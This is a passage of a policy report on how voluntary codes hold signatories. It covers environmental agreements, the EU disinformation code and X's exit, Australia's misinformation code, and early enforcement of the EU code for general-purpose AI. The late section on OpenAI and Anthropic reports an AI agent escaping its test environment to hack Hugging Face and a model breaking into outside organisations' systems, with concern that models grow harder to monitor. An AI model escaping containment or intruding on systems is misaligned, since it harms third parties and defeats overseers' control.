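Martin and colleagues acknowledge that Ekins and Etheridge reached a different conclusion in 2006, arguing that the levy and agreements together saved more carbon than a levy without discounts would have, because negotiating targets made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. This could have happened in some firms, but the conclusion depends on the official savings being real, and those savings look much smaller if firms would have become more efficient anyway. The comparison of plants doesn't rule out some benefit from greater awareness, but it was smaller than the effect of paying the full levy.

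### German declarations to avoid a tax

In Germany, industry and trade associations made a voluntary declaration on reducing CO2. Dawson and Segerson cite research showing that the threat of a carbon tax prompted agreements in the energy sector, and they give a similar account of Norwegian agreements on packaging waste. While the tax was only a threat, a company outside such a declaration paid no special tax, so it could gain from its association's promise without doing anything itself, just as a carmaker could rely on ACEA's other members.

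Associations made the declaration, so almost a whole industry could appear to take part without each company deciding to. The German case is therefore good evidence that a threatened tax can get an industry to negotiate, but weak evidence about how much individual firms then did.

### Which backstops raised more than participation?

| Agreement | What firms outside it faced | Who took part | Evidence on stringency |
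|---|---|---|---|
| Car commitments | A possible law, with limits from 2012 | Makers of nearly all new cars | Large cuts, but ACEA missed its target |
| Dutch long-term covenants | An energy-saving law, rarely enforced | About 1,100 organisations in the later covenants | Early covenants caused a quarter to a half of savings |
| Dutch Benchmarking Covenant | Possible extra national measures | Nearly all energy-intensive firms | Little or no extra saving |
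| Danish agreements | The full tax | Energy-intensive firms that wanted the rebate | Binding on each firm, but the extra effect is unclear |
| UK agreements | The full levy | Mostly large energy users | Easy targets and smaller savings than under the full levy |
| German declarations | A possible tax on everyone | Industry associations | Unclear |

The UK discount and the promise in the Dutch Benchmarking Covenant raised participation but apparently didn't lead to stricter targets. Both governments gave firms something valuable and asked for little in return. The UK government could have asked for more, since a plant that saved £120,000 by joining would have had reason to accept a target that cost almost that much to meet. But officials didn't know each plant's costs, and they may have avoided pushing firms harder for fear of making them less competitive.

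The early Dutch covenants, which required specific measures from each firm, have the best evidence of raising both. Linking tax refunds to proven progress later strengthened this approach. The Danish repayment rule used the same principle, though its effect on energy use is less certain. The threat of a law brought in almost the whole car industry, but manufacturers had individual duties only once the law existed.

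The EU code avoids the main weakness of the carmakers' commitment because the AI Act already gives each provider its own duties. It is closer to the Dutch covenants, where a law covered firms whether or not they signed, but authorities seldom checked those that didn't. The easier treatment the Commission promises signatories works somewhat like a tax discount. It gives firms a reason to sign, but it will make them do more only if they can lose it by not keeping their commitments.

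## Can reporting hold signatories, and what follows when one leaves? Codes for online platforms

European officials could follow the carmakers' progress because every new car has an official emissions figure. There is no comparable figure for disinformation, so the EU's disinformation code has relied on online platforms to describe what they do about it. Twitter left the code in 2023. Early in 2025, a few months before the code gained legal weight, the remaining platforms dropped almost a third of their commitments.

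### From self-regulation to a legal benchmark

Large platforms and advertising groups signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and reported on their own progress. In 2020 the European Commission found that signatories applied the code unevenly across countries, and that it lacked performance indicators and adequate monitoring. The Commission published guidance on fixing these shortcomings in May 2021, according to the website of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. A wider group of organisations then joined the signatories in rewriting the code.

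The strengthened code of June 2022 had 44 commitments and 128 measures, according to the European Commission. They cover advertising money, political ads, fake accounts and other manipulation, and support for users, researchers and fact-checkers. For each commitment, signatories have to answer questions in writing and supply figures. On media literacy, for example, a platform has to report how often people saw its educational material. Large platforms report twice a year.

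The drafters meant the 2022 code to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections and public debate. Signatories asked for the conversion in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it in early 2025, and the conversion took effect on 1 July.

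Since the conversion, "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the DSA, according to the European Commission. But independent auditors check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. A platform that gets a negative finding has one month to deal with the auditors' recommendations, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The non-profit, itself a signatory, adds that refusing to take part without a valid explanation can count against a platform. That warning comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that doesn't create a duty by itself.

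### Choosing commitments one by one

A platform joins the disinformation code by filling in a subscription document that lists the commitments and measures it accepts for each of its services. In 2022, the four large companies still in the code (Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok) accepted an average of 77 of 132 items per service. Democracy Reporting International's count of 132 consists of 128 measures and four commitments that have no separate measures.

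Letting signatories choose their measures is reasonable, because some make no sense for a search engine or a private messaging app, and others are for fact-checkers or research groups. But the same procedure makes it easy to withdraw from part of the code. A company can submit a new document with fewer items and remain a signatory, which avoids the publicity that Twitter attracted by leaving.

A company can even drop the commitments that would let others check it. In 2025 Microsoft Advertising withdrew from measures on yearly progress reports and on outside audits of its reports and advertising rules. It is still a signatory, though it also gave up a commitment to provide enough money and staff to carry out the code.

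Letting platforms choose their commitments also makes the Commission's phrase "full adherence" hard to interpret. It could mean keeping every relevant commitment or only those a platform selected. On the second reading, a platform that selected 30 easy commitments and kept them all could claim full adherence, while one that kept 90 of 100 harder commitments could not. The EU code for general-purpose AI limits this problem because firms choose among three chapters, as xAI did, rather than among individual measures.

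### Twitter leaves the code

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, four months after the company signed the strengthened code. When the first reports came out in early 2023, Twitter was the only major platform that hadn't submitted a complete one, according to a Time article excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. The Commission said Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitments to empower fact-checkers.

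The other companies did better, but not by as much as this suggests. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined the reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found that the platforms had only partly complied. Their answers often lacked detail or relevance, and figures were sometimes missing or unreliable. Some claims were doubtful, and others had proved wrong in the past.

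Nine academics reviewed the same reports and found missing or incomplete answers to 55% of the requests for written information, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Twitter can't account for most of that. If each of the five companies had received the same number of requests and Twitter had answered none fully, the other four would still have given missing or incomplete answers to about 44% of theirs.

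On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the internal market, announced that Twitter had left the code. He said its obligations remained, because fighting disinformation would become a legal duty under the DSA that August. Twitter, which became X in July, could stop reporting under the code, but the DSA still required it to assess and reduce risks, keep a public archive of its ads and give researchers access to public data.

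### Enforcement against X

The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023. The part closest to the code concerned illegal content and X's measures against the manipulation of information. The rest concerned transparency and misleading design.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. Users could buy a blue checkmark that suggested X had verified who they were. X's ad archive lacked information that researchers needed to find scams and propaganda, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches make disinformation harder to study, but none of the three was a failure to limit it. The Commission appears to have made no public decision on the part of the case about information manipulation.

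The fine wasn't a penalty for leaving the code either, since a signatory could have been fined for the same conduct. It came two and a half years after Twitter left. Breton was right that legal duties remained, but for most of that time a platform considering leaving too would have seen an open investigation and no penalty.

In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan for correcting the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The plan covers the breaches behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), so it doesn't restore X's old commitments on fact-checking or media literacy. X has six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is asking the EU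 courts to overturn the fine and that the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side.

National authorities have also acted. In October 2026 X lost an Irish High Court case about how the country's media regulator handles users' complaints, according to *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from the Brussels non-profit EU DisinfoLab. A later issue reports that the French media regulator, Arcom, ordered X, Meta and Telegram to block accounts of Russian media and public figures under EU sanctions. That order does bear on disinformation, but its legal basis is the sanctions, and Meta received it despite having signed the code.

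Meta signed the code but still faces enforcement under the DSA. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly risk assessments. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The case concerns fraud, so it does not test whether Meta kept its promises on disinformation.

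### What the reports revealed

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) is the most detailed check on the platforms that stayed. It covers eight commitments and seven services from four companies, from January to June 2024. Botan and Meyer led the work for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy experts.

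Two reviewers read each service's report and applied the same checklist. For the commitment to help users recognise disinformation, they asked whether the platform had named the fact-checkers it worked with in their country, how many labels it had applied and whether it had studied the labels' effects. They then looked for outside evidence of what it reported. The ratings measure how complete and verifiable the reports were.

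| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High or partial |
| Tools to identify disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Researchers' access to anonymous data | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Rules for access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
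| Cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in services | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Botan and Meyer rate TikTok's media literacy work as high in their summary but partial in their detailed discussion. Even if it counts as high, only 4 of the 32 ratings are high, and 12 are low. Microsoft got the lowest rating on every commitment, although Botan and Meyer say that its result should be considered in light of the particular risks of its services.

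EDMO also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how useful the platforms' work was. Their views differed sharply from the ratings of the reports. TikTok's report on data access was among the best, but the experts judged its support for researchers poor. They rated Meta's support for researchers excellent, although its reports on that support were partial at best. A platform's reporting can therefore be better or worse than the support it gives researchers.

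The survey is too small to rank the companies with much confidence. Only 21 people gave valid answers on help for users, 35 on research and 41 on fact-checking. Of the 103 collaborations they described, 63 were with Facebook or Instagram, and many of those were fact-checking agreements. Respondents therefore knew Meta best, and some worked with the company they were judging.

The European fact-checkers' network, EFCSN, reached a similar overall verdict in its review *Commitments unfulfilled* (2024), concluding that most platforms needed to make significant changes. Many fact-checkers depend on platforms for money, which gives them an interest in the outcome, but their conclusion agrees with those of EDMO's reviewers and the academics who studied the first reports.

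Better reports still wouldn't show whether the code works. EU DisinfoLab (2026) points out that the code never defines success, and that counts of labels or deleted posts measure activity rather than impact. A platform that labels 10,000 false posts has labelled most of them if there were 12,000, but only 1% if there were a million. EU DisinfoLab would rather know whether the people spreading disinformation had lost reach, revenue and influence. It isn't neutral, since it has long doubted that a voluntary code could deal with problems rooted in platforms' business models, but the code's text clearly lacks a benchmark.

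Democracy Reporting International notes, however, that the reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for access to platforms' public data under the DSA and how many applications had succeeded. After X left the code, outsiders could no longer use these figures to compare it with its competitors on data access, one of the subjects for which the Commission later fined it.

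### The cuts of January 2025

The platforms had to submit new subscription documents before the code could come under the DSA, and the Commission published these documents on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's counts for 11 services add up to 845 accepted measures in 2022 and 581 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

| Company | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change | Main subjects dropped |
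|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 223 | 101 | −55% | All fact-checking and political advertising, most research support |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | All political advertising, some fact-checking and user tools |
| Google | 216 | 155 | −28% | All fact-checking and political advertising |
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% | Some research support and user tools |

The fall of 31% understates the change because many measures concern running the code itself, such as reporting, maintaining a shared website and attending a task force, and the companies kept most of these. Without them, the average service went from about 45 measures to 25, a fall of 44%. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those on support for researchers by 52%.

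Every company withdrew from the commitment to develop and fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted sensitive data. EDMO was already working on such a body. The commitment was among those on which the platforms' reports had scored worst, so the companies were partly giving up work they had barely begun.

The same may be true of much of what Microsoft dropped, given its low scores, but it is not true of Google's cuts. The reviewers had given Google high ratings for working with fact-checkers and using their work in its services, yet it withdrew from both commitments. Google may have continued some of this work voluntarily, but its reports for early 2024 did not indicate what it would commit to a year later.

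The companies' explanations vary in quality. Google said the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" and that it had other tools, but didn't name them in its subscription document. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said the measures were disproportionate to its risks. But in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated the overall risk from election misinformation and similar problems as high, and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

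The companies had a better case on political advertising. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the measures no longer applied because they didn't allow political ads. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban also needs checking, and that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforced the ban.

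Whether the code became weaker overall depends on how well companies carry out their remaining measures. Suppose the average service used to carry out half of its 45 substantive measures, or about 22. With 25 measures left, it would have to carry out almost 90% of them to do as much as before. Yearly audits could improve compliance, but going from half to almost 90% would be a very large increase. The calculation also counts every measure equally, although dropping a rule on political ads matters little at a company that actually keeps them off its service.

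### Did Twitter's exit lead the others to cut back?

The companies that cut their commitments did so 20 months after Twitter left, which is a long time for simple imitation. The pattern of cuts doesn't suggest that they were trying to keep up with X either. Facebook and Instagram, which compete with X for users and advertisers, dropped about 15% of their measures, while Bing, a search engine, dropped 56%.

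Conversion into a DSA code explains the timing better. Every platform had to fill in a new document, and an auditor would check whatever the platform accepted. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International found this unconvincing because the code's questions and indicators are more specific than the DSA. A company could reply that an auditor can more easily find a breach when a promise is specific.

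WhatsApp and Messenger, which were in principle outside the DSA's scope, dropped only about 9% of their measures. This is weak evidence that fear of audits led other platforms to drop more. But WhatsApp and Messenger had accepted few measures in the first place, and fear of audits can't explain why LinkedIn cut 53% of its measures and Facebook only 14%, since both faced audits.

New rules on political advertising account for another part of the cuts. An EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political ads was due to apply from October 2025. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop accepting such ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025, blaming "unworkable requirements" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Measures on political advertising make up 58 of the 264 that the companies dropped (22%), so most of the cuts need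 another explanation even if the regulation and existing bans explain all 58.

Political pressure in the United States may also have made withdrawal easier, but it doesn't predict which companies withdrew most. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, as X does. Yet Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in the EU code, while Microsoft and Google, which had made no comparable announcement, dropped theirs.

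Twitter's exit may still have influenced the other platforms by showing that a signatory could leave without a quick penalty. In January 2025 the Commission had not yet fined X. The others stayed, presumably because a signature still helped them show that they were reducing risks, but they signed up to fewer commitments, which the code allowed.

TikTok agreed to keep certain fact-checking commitments only if other signatories with similar services did the same, which is the only direct evidence that one platform's promises depended on another's. The European carmakers had made a comparable assumption about their Japanese and Korean rivals, but they had to go through a joint review before changing their target, a step that TikTok's condition doesn't include. YouTube, which also hosts short videos, had already dropped its fact-checking measures, so TikTok could arguably have claimed from the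 start that its condition wasn't met. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to follow if Meta withdrew.

Companies will face a similar choice when the AI Office updates the EU code for general-purpose AI and asks them to sign again. The experience with the disinformation code suggests watching what the large developers accept in the new version, even if none of them leaves.

### Testing platforms from outside

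The EU's code on illegal hate speech instead relies on outside groups to check companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in 2016 to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. To test them, civil society groups in many EU countries reported posts over several weeks and recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it removed the post. The Commission then published the results.

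In the first test, in late 2016, the companies reviewed 40% of reports within 24 hours and removed 28% of the posts. By 2020 they were reviewing 90% within 24 hours and removing 71%. By 2022 both figures had fallen to about 64%. That decline would have been much harder to see from the companies' own reports alone.

The rise after 2016 doesn't prove that the code worked. Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened large fines for leaving obviously illegal posts online, and companies may have improved for that reason. They may also have paid special attention to groups they knew were testing them. The tests also don't measure how much hate speech went unreported, but they do measure a company's behaviour directly and allow comparisons over time.

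X signed the revised hate speech code that came under the DSA in January 2025, with outside groups still testing signatories' compliance. A few weeks later, the major platforms other than X agreed to bring their disinformation commitments under the same law, as Agence Europe notes in *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. X therefore wasn't refusing every EU code. The hate speech code added less to its duties than promises on fact-checking would have, because platforms must already remove hate speech that breaks national law once they know about it.

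That difference also limits where the method can be used. A tester can report an illegal post and check whether the platform removes it, but most disinformation is legal, and signatories to the disinformation code don't promise to remove it. Most of the AI code's safety commitments are even harder for outsiders to test because they concern evaluations and security inside the company.

### Removing a signatory: X in Australia

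Australia's code on misinformation allows its administrator to expel a company. The Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), a trade association for online platforms, launched the code in 2021. Independent members of a complaints committee decide whether a signatory has broken it. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), none of them may belong to DIGI or to a signatory.

On 26 September 2023 the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that people in Australia could no longer report political misinformation on X. A referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, was less than three weeks away. The group tried to contact X the next day, according to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, and made a formal complaint in October.

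The committee upheld the complaint in late November and removed X as a signatory. Its finding covered only the closed reporting channel, not any post on X, according to iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"*. This made the case easy to decide, since the committee didn't have to judge what was true or how much harm a post had done. Brookes reports in *Musk shtick* that X had also stopped cooperating with DIGI.

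Expulsion was the strongest penalty available, and it released X from its reporting commitments under the code. A company that wants to report less may not mind that. Expulsion also seems to have done limited damage to X's standing with the rest of the industry. DIGI listed X as a member of the association again in February 2024, although membership didn't make it a signatory to the code, according to Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees*. DIGI suspended the membership in June 2025 over the unpaid fees.

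The Australian government tried to back the code with a law giving the media regulator, ACMA, powers to enforce rules on misinformation. The attempt failed in late 2024, leaving DIGI's code as the only instrument of its kind in the country (UTS, 2025). ACMA still monitors signatories and advises the government on whether the code is adequate, as its *Fourth report on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements* describes. But it has no comparable information from companies outside the code.

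Expulsion stopped X from presenting itself as a signatory after it broke its promises, whereas Microsoft Advertising can drop more than half of its measures and stay on the EU list. The EU has the advantage after a company leaves, because the DSA still applies to that company. Neither system removes a signatory that breaks its commitments and then examines it more closely under a binding law.

### The disinformation code in late 2026

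In March 2026, signatories published their first reports since the conversion, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Auditors can now check whether the largest platforms keep their remaining commitments, but audits can't restore the ones that companies dropped. In July, EU DisinfoLab warned that the code risked "going nowhere" and noted that it hadn't come up at the latest meeting of the DSA's board of regulators.

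The code is still attracting civil society groups. It had 42 signatories in February 2025 (Code of Conduct on Disinformation, *The Code*), and QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) calls the group the first climate information specialist to join. Such groups can help to check the platforms, but they don't replace the measures that the platforms dropped.

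Fact-checking could shrink further. In September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes, its system of user-written notes, in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warned that the notes could not replace professional fact-checkers. The test doesn't include the EU, but in January 2025 Meta reserved the right to reconsider its European fact-checking commitments. If it gives them up, TikTok can cite its own condition and do the same.

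## Has signing the EU code brought different treatment?

Platforms that signed the disinformation code still faced cases under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over AI developers since 2 August 2026, so outsiders can start to compare how it treats signatories and non-signatories of the EU code. But only four months have passed, and the Commission has said little about which firms it has questioned. The two best-documented recipients of its questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the code.

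### What the Commission told each group to expect

The European Commission promised firms "streamlined compliance" with the AI Act if they signed the code. Signatories would have less paperwork, more legal certainty and the benefit of the doubt just after signing. Other firms would have to justify their own measures and might face more requests for information. The Commission's *General FAQ* is the most specific about how treatment would differ.

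The Commission expected to ask non-signatories more questions only because it would know less about them. It never promised not to question signatories, who can expect fewer questions only if they actually tell the AI Office more than other firms do.

The promise of good faith mattered less during the first year because the Commission couldn't yet compel anyone. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that, according to Virkkunen, complying with requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative" and doesn't limit the description to signatories, so firms outside the code may have had much the same experience.

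### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories have their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year. It may comment on planned guidance, but its comments don't replace public consultation.

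The CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at the meeting on 17 July 2026. These clauses, which some developers include in their safety frameworks, allow a developer to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that firms should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

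The AI Office also explained a copyright measure that requires signatories to help rightsholders learn about their web crawlers, including whether the crawlers obey robots.txt files. The Office expects signatories to publish the other methods they use to detect and respect opt-outs.

In both cases the AI Office gave its own interpretation, and the published account doesn't record how the companies responded. Signatories therefore have a continuing voice in how the code is interpreted, but there is no sign that they can decide its meaning. A company that hears an interpretation early can still change its plans, or object before the AI Office puts that interpretation into formal guidance. Meta can read the published summary but can't object at the meeting.

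Critics of the drafting process might worry that companies will use interpretation to soften provisions they couldn't remove from the text. Both July interpretations were fairly strict, which is mildly reassuring. The Taskforce also isn't the only source of interpretation. In October 2026, the European Commission published a legal analysis of Commitment 8 that relied on ordinary methods of reading EU law and on practice in other safety-critical industries.

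### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later.

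She said that the AI Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen added that some providers hadn't received the request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. This is the closest thing to official evidence that a firm with a good relationship can avoid formal questions. But she didn't say that the firms left out were signatories. Taskforce members are obvious candidates, since they meet the AI Office regularly. A firm that had recently reported a serious incident would also have been in close contact with the AI Office, whether or not it had signed.

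The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Signing the code wouldn't have excused either failure. The public list in August contained 21 full signatories and xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received the questions were outside the code.

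Reuters gave a slightly different account in October, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). It reported that the August requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, and that questions about transparency and copyright came later. Euractiv's version is more convincing because it appeared in the same week as the requests and fits Mätzler's account of a general request with extra questions for a smaller group.

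The Commission hasn't published the names of the companies it contacted in August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply to Euractiv's questions. Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that Chinese start-ups had received requests. No major Chinese developer has signed the code, so these start-ups probably hadn't either.

Without the recipients' names, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office sent its August safety requests mainly to Meta and Chinese developers or to several large signatories too. Its promises would suggest that it continued to talk informally to the large signatories instead.

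### OpenAI and Anthropic

More is known about the questions that followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The other involved an Anthropic model that broke into the systems of three organisations outside the company.

Asked about the OpenAI incident on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission was in close contact with both companies, according to AFP's report of the briefing, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

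dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had nonetheless formally demanded information from both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). On 9 October, the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well developers can monitor their models.

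In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report on the request by Maximilian Henning of the news service Rapporteur, who cited a Commission spokesperson. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

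OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients named in the press whose identification is supported by a Commission spokesperson. The spokesperson's comments concern the incident questions, so they don't confirm that either company was among the August recipients. If both were left out in August, their close dialogue with the Commission delayed formal questions by about six weeks.

Signing clearly didn't protect the companies from questions, but the incidents were serious enough that any provider would have faced them. A fair comparison would need a provider that hadn't signed and had a similar incident, and the reporting on the requests doesn't identify one. It is more telling that the AI Office needed more information than the companies had volunteered. The case for asking signatories fewer questions depends on the AI Office already understanding what they do, and in these two cases it evidently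 didn't understand enough.

The companies may also have a legal defence unrelated to the code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the act's research exemption applies to testing. Virkkunen told Reuters that the act covers a model's entire life. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have trouble penalising either company, even if it broke a promise in the code.

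### From a request to a fine

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers, with a possible fine for not replying | Used since 24 August |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts | None announced |
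| Corrective measures | Require a firm to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Impose up to 3% of a large firm's worldwide turnover | None announced |

If a company doesn't answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second, after which the company risks a fine. The maximum fine Reuters gave, 7% of turnover, is the act's limit for banned uses of AI, not for breaches by providers of general-purpose models.

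The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure for the later steps. For an evaluation, the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights or access to the computers that run it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person had a contract with any provider in the previous twelve months. This rule protects independence but could make qualified evaluators even harder to find.

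If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A company that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. We can therefore learn very little from the absence of fines after four months.

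These rules on access, temporary measures and proceedings are the same for signatories and other providers. Signing can still affect the size of a fine, and the Commission has discretion over which firms to investigate.

### How much has signing helped?

Even a complete list of the firms that received requests from the AI Office could be misleading. Most large Western developers have signed the code, and they would get more questions than small firms whether or not they had signed, because their models pose greater risks. Suppose the AI Office sent requests to 40 firms as follows.

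| Type of firm | Signatories | Requests to each | Abstainers | Requests to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Other developers | 10 | 1 | 18 | 2 |

In this invented case, signatories receive one fewer request than abstainers of the same type of firm. The overall averages make signing seem to bring more requests, since the average signatory receives 3 and the average abstainer 2.4. The prominence of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that signing has no benefit. The AI Office could settle much of the question by publishing the number of requests for each type of firm, without naming any firms.

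The other promised benefits are even harder to check. No published figures compare how much paperwork signatories and non-signatories have to do. Signatories have gained some legal certainty because they know which text the AI Office will check them against, although parts of it, such as Commitment 8, were unclear when they signed.

The AI Office may judge non-signatories by the code too. Mätzler reads the August requests as showing that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is one lawyer's wording, but if the AI Office does take this view, a firm gains less by not signing than it might have hoped.

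In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the code also leaves providers a lot of freedom over what to disclose. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it may overstate what the model can do, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower risk. Martino Lena wants the next version of the code to make firms disclose such choices in a common format.

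If the AI Office checks only whether signatories follow their own criteria, signing could bring an advantage that does little for safety. The office has a practical reason to rely on signatories' reports, because only about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to use its full range of powers.

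The AI Office has begun to prepare for closer checks, using the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Signatories would probably face such checks as much as anyone else, since they build most of the advanced models from Western companies. The checks would also make it less important whether a firm had described its measures in the code's terms, because the AI Office could inspect the measures directly.

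xAI may eventually provide the best comparison, because the same company is a signatory for safety and an outsider for copyright. If the AI Office readily accepted its safety reports but kept questioning it about copyright, neither the company's size nor its home country could explain the difference. xAI might simply have weaker copyright practices, however, and the Commission hasn't disclosed whether it has sent the company either kind of request.

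## Does one missing developer matter more for AI?

A developer that stays out of the EU code takes a risk with the AI Office and may also leave the public less safe. How much less safe depends on the type of harm. In Dawson and Segerson's pollution model, half of the firms could stay out and total emissions would still meet the target, because the others cut more. An AI code can likewise provide most of its protection without one developer if the danger is that a company's own model goes wrong. Criminals who want to misuse AI, however, may need only one capable model without safeguards.

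### Sea walls and missile defence

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so the lowest stretch decides how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this kind of shared protection a weakest-link good. If *xᵢ* is the height of resident *i*'s wall, the island's protection is

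*X* = min(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*)

Pollution control is usually closer to a sum, *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*, in which extra effort by one firm makes up for missing effort by another. Hirshleifer also described best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. His example was missile defence, where one successful shot protects the whole city.

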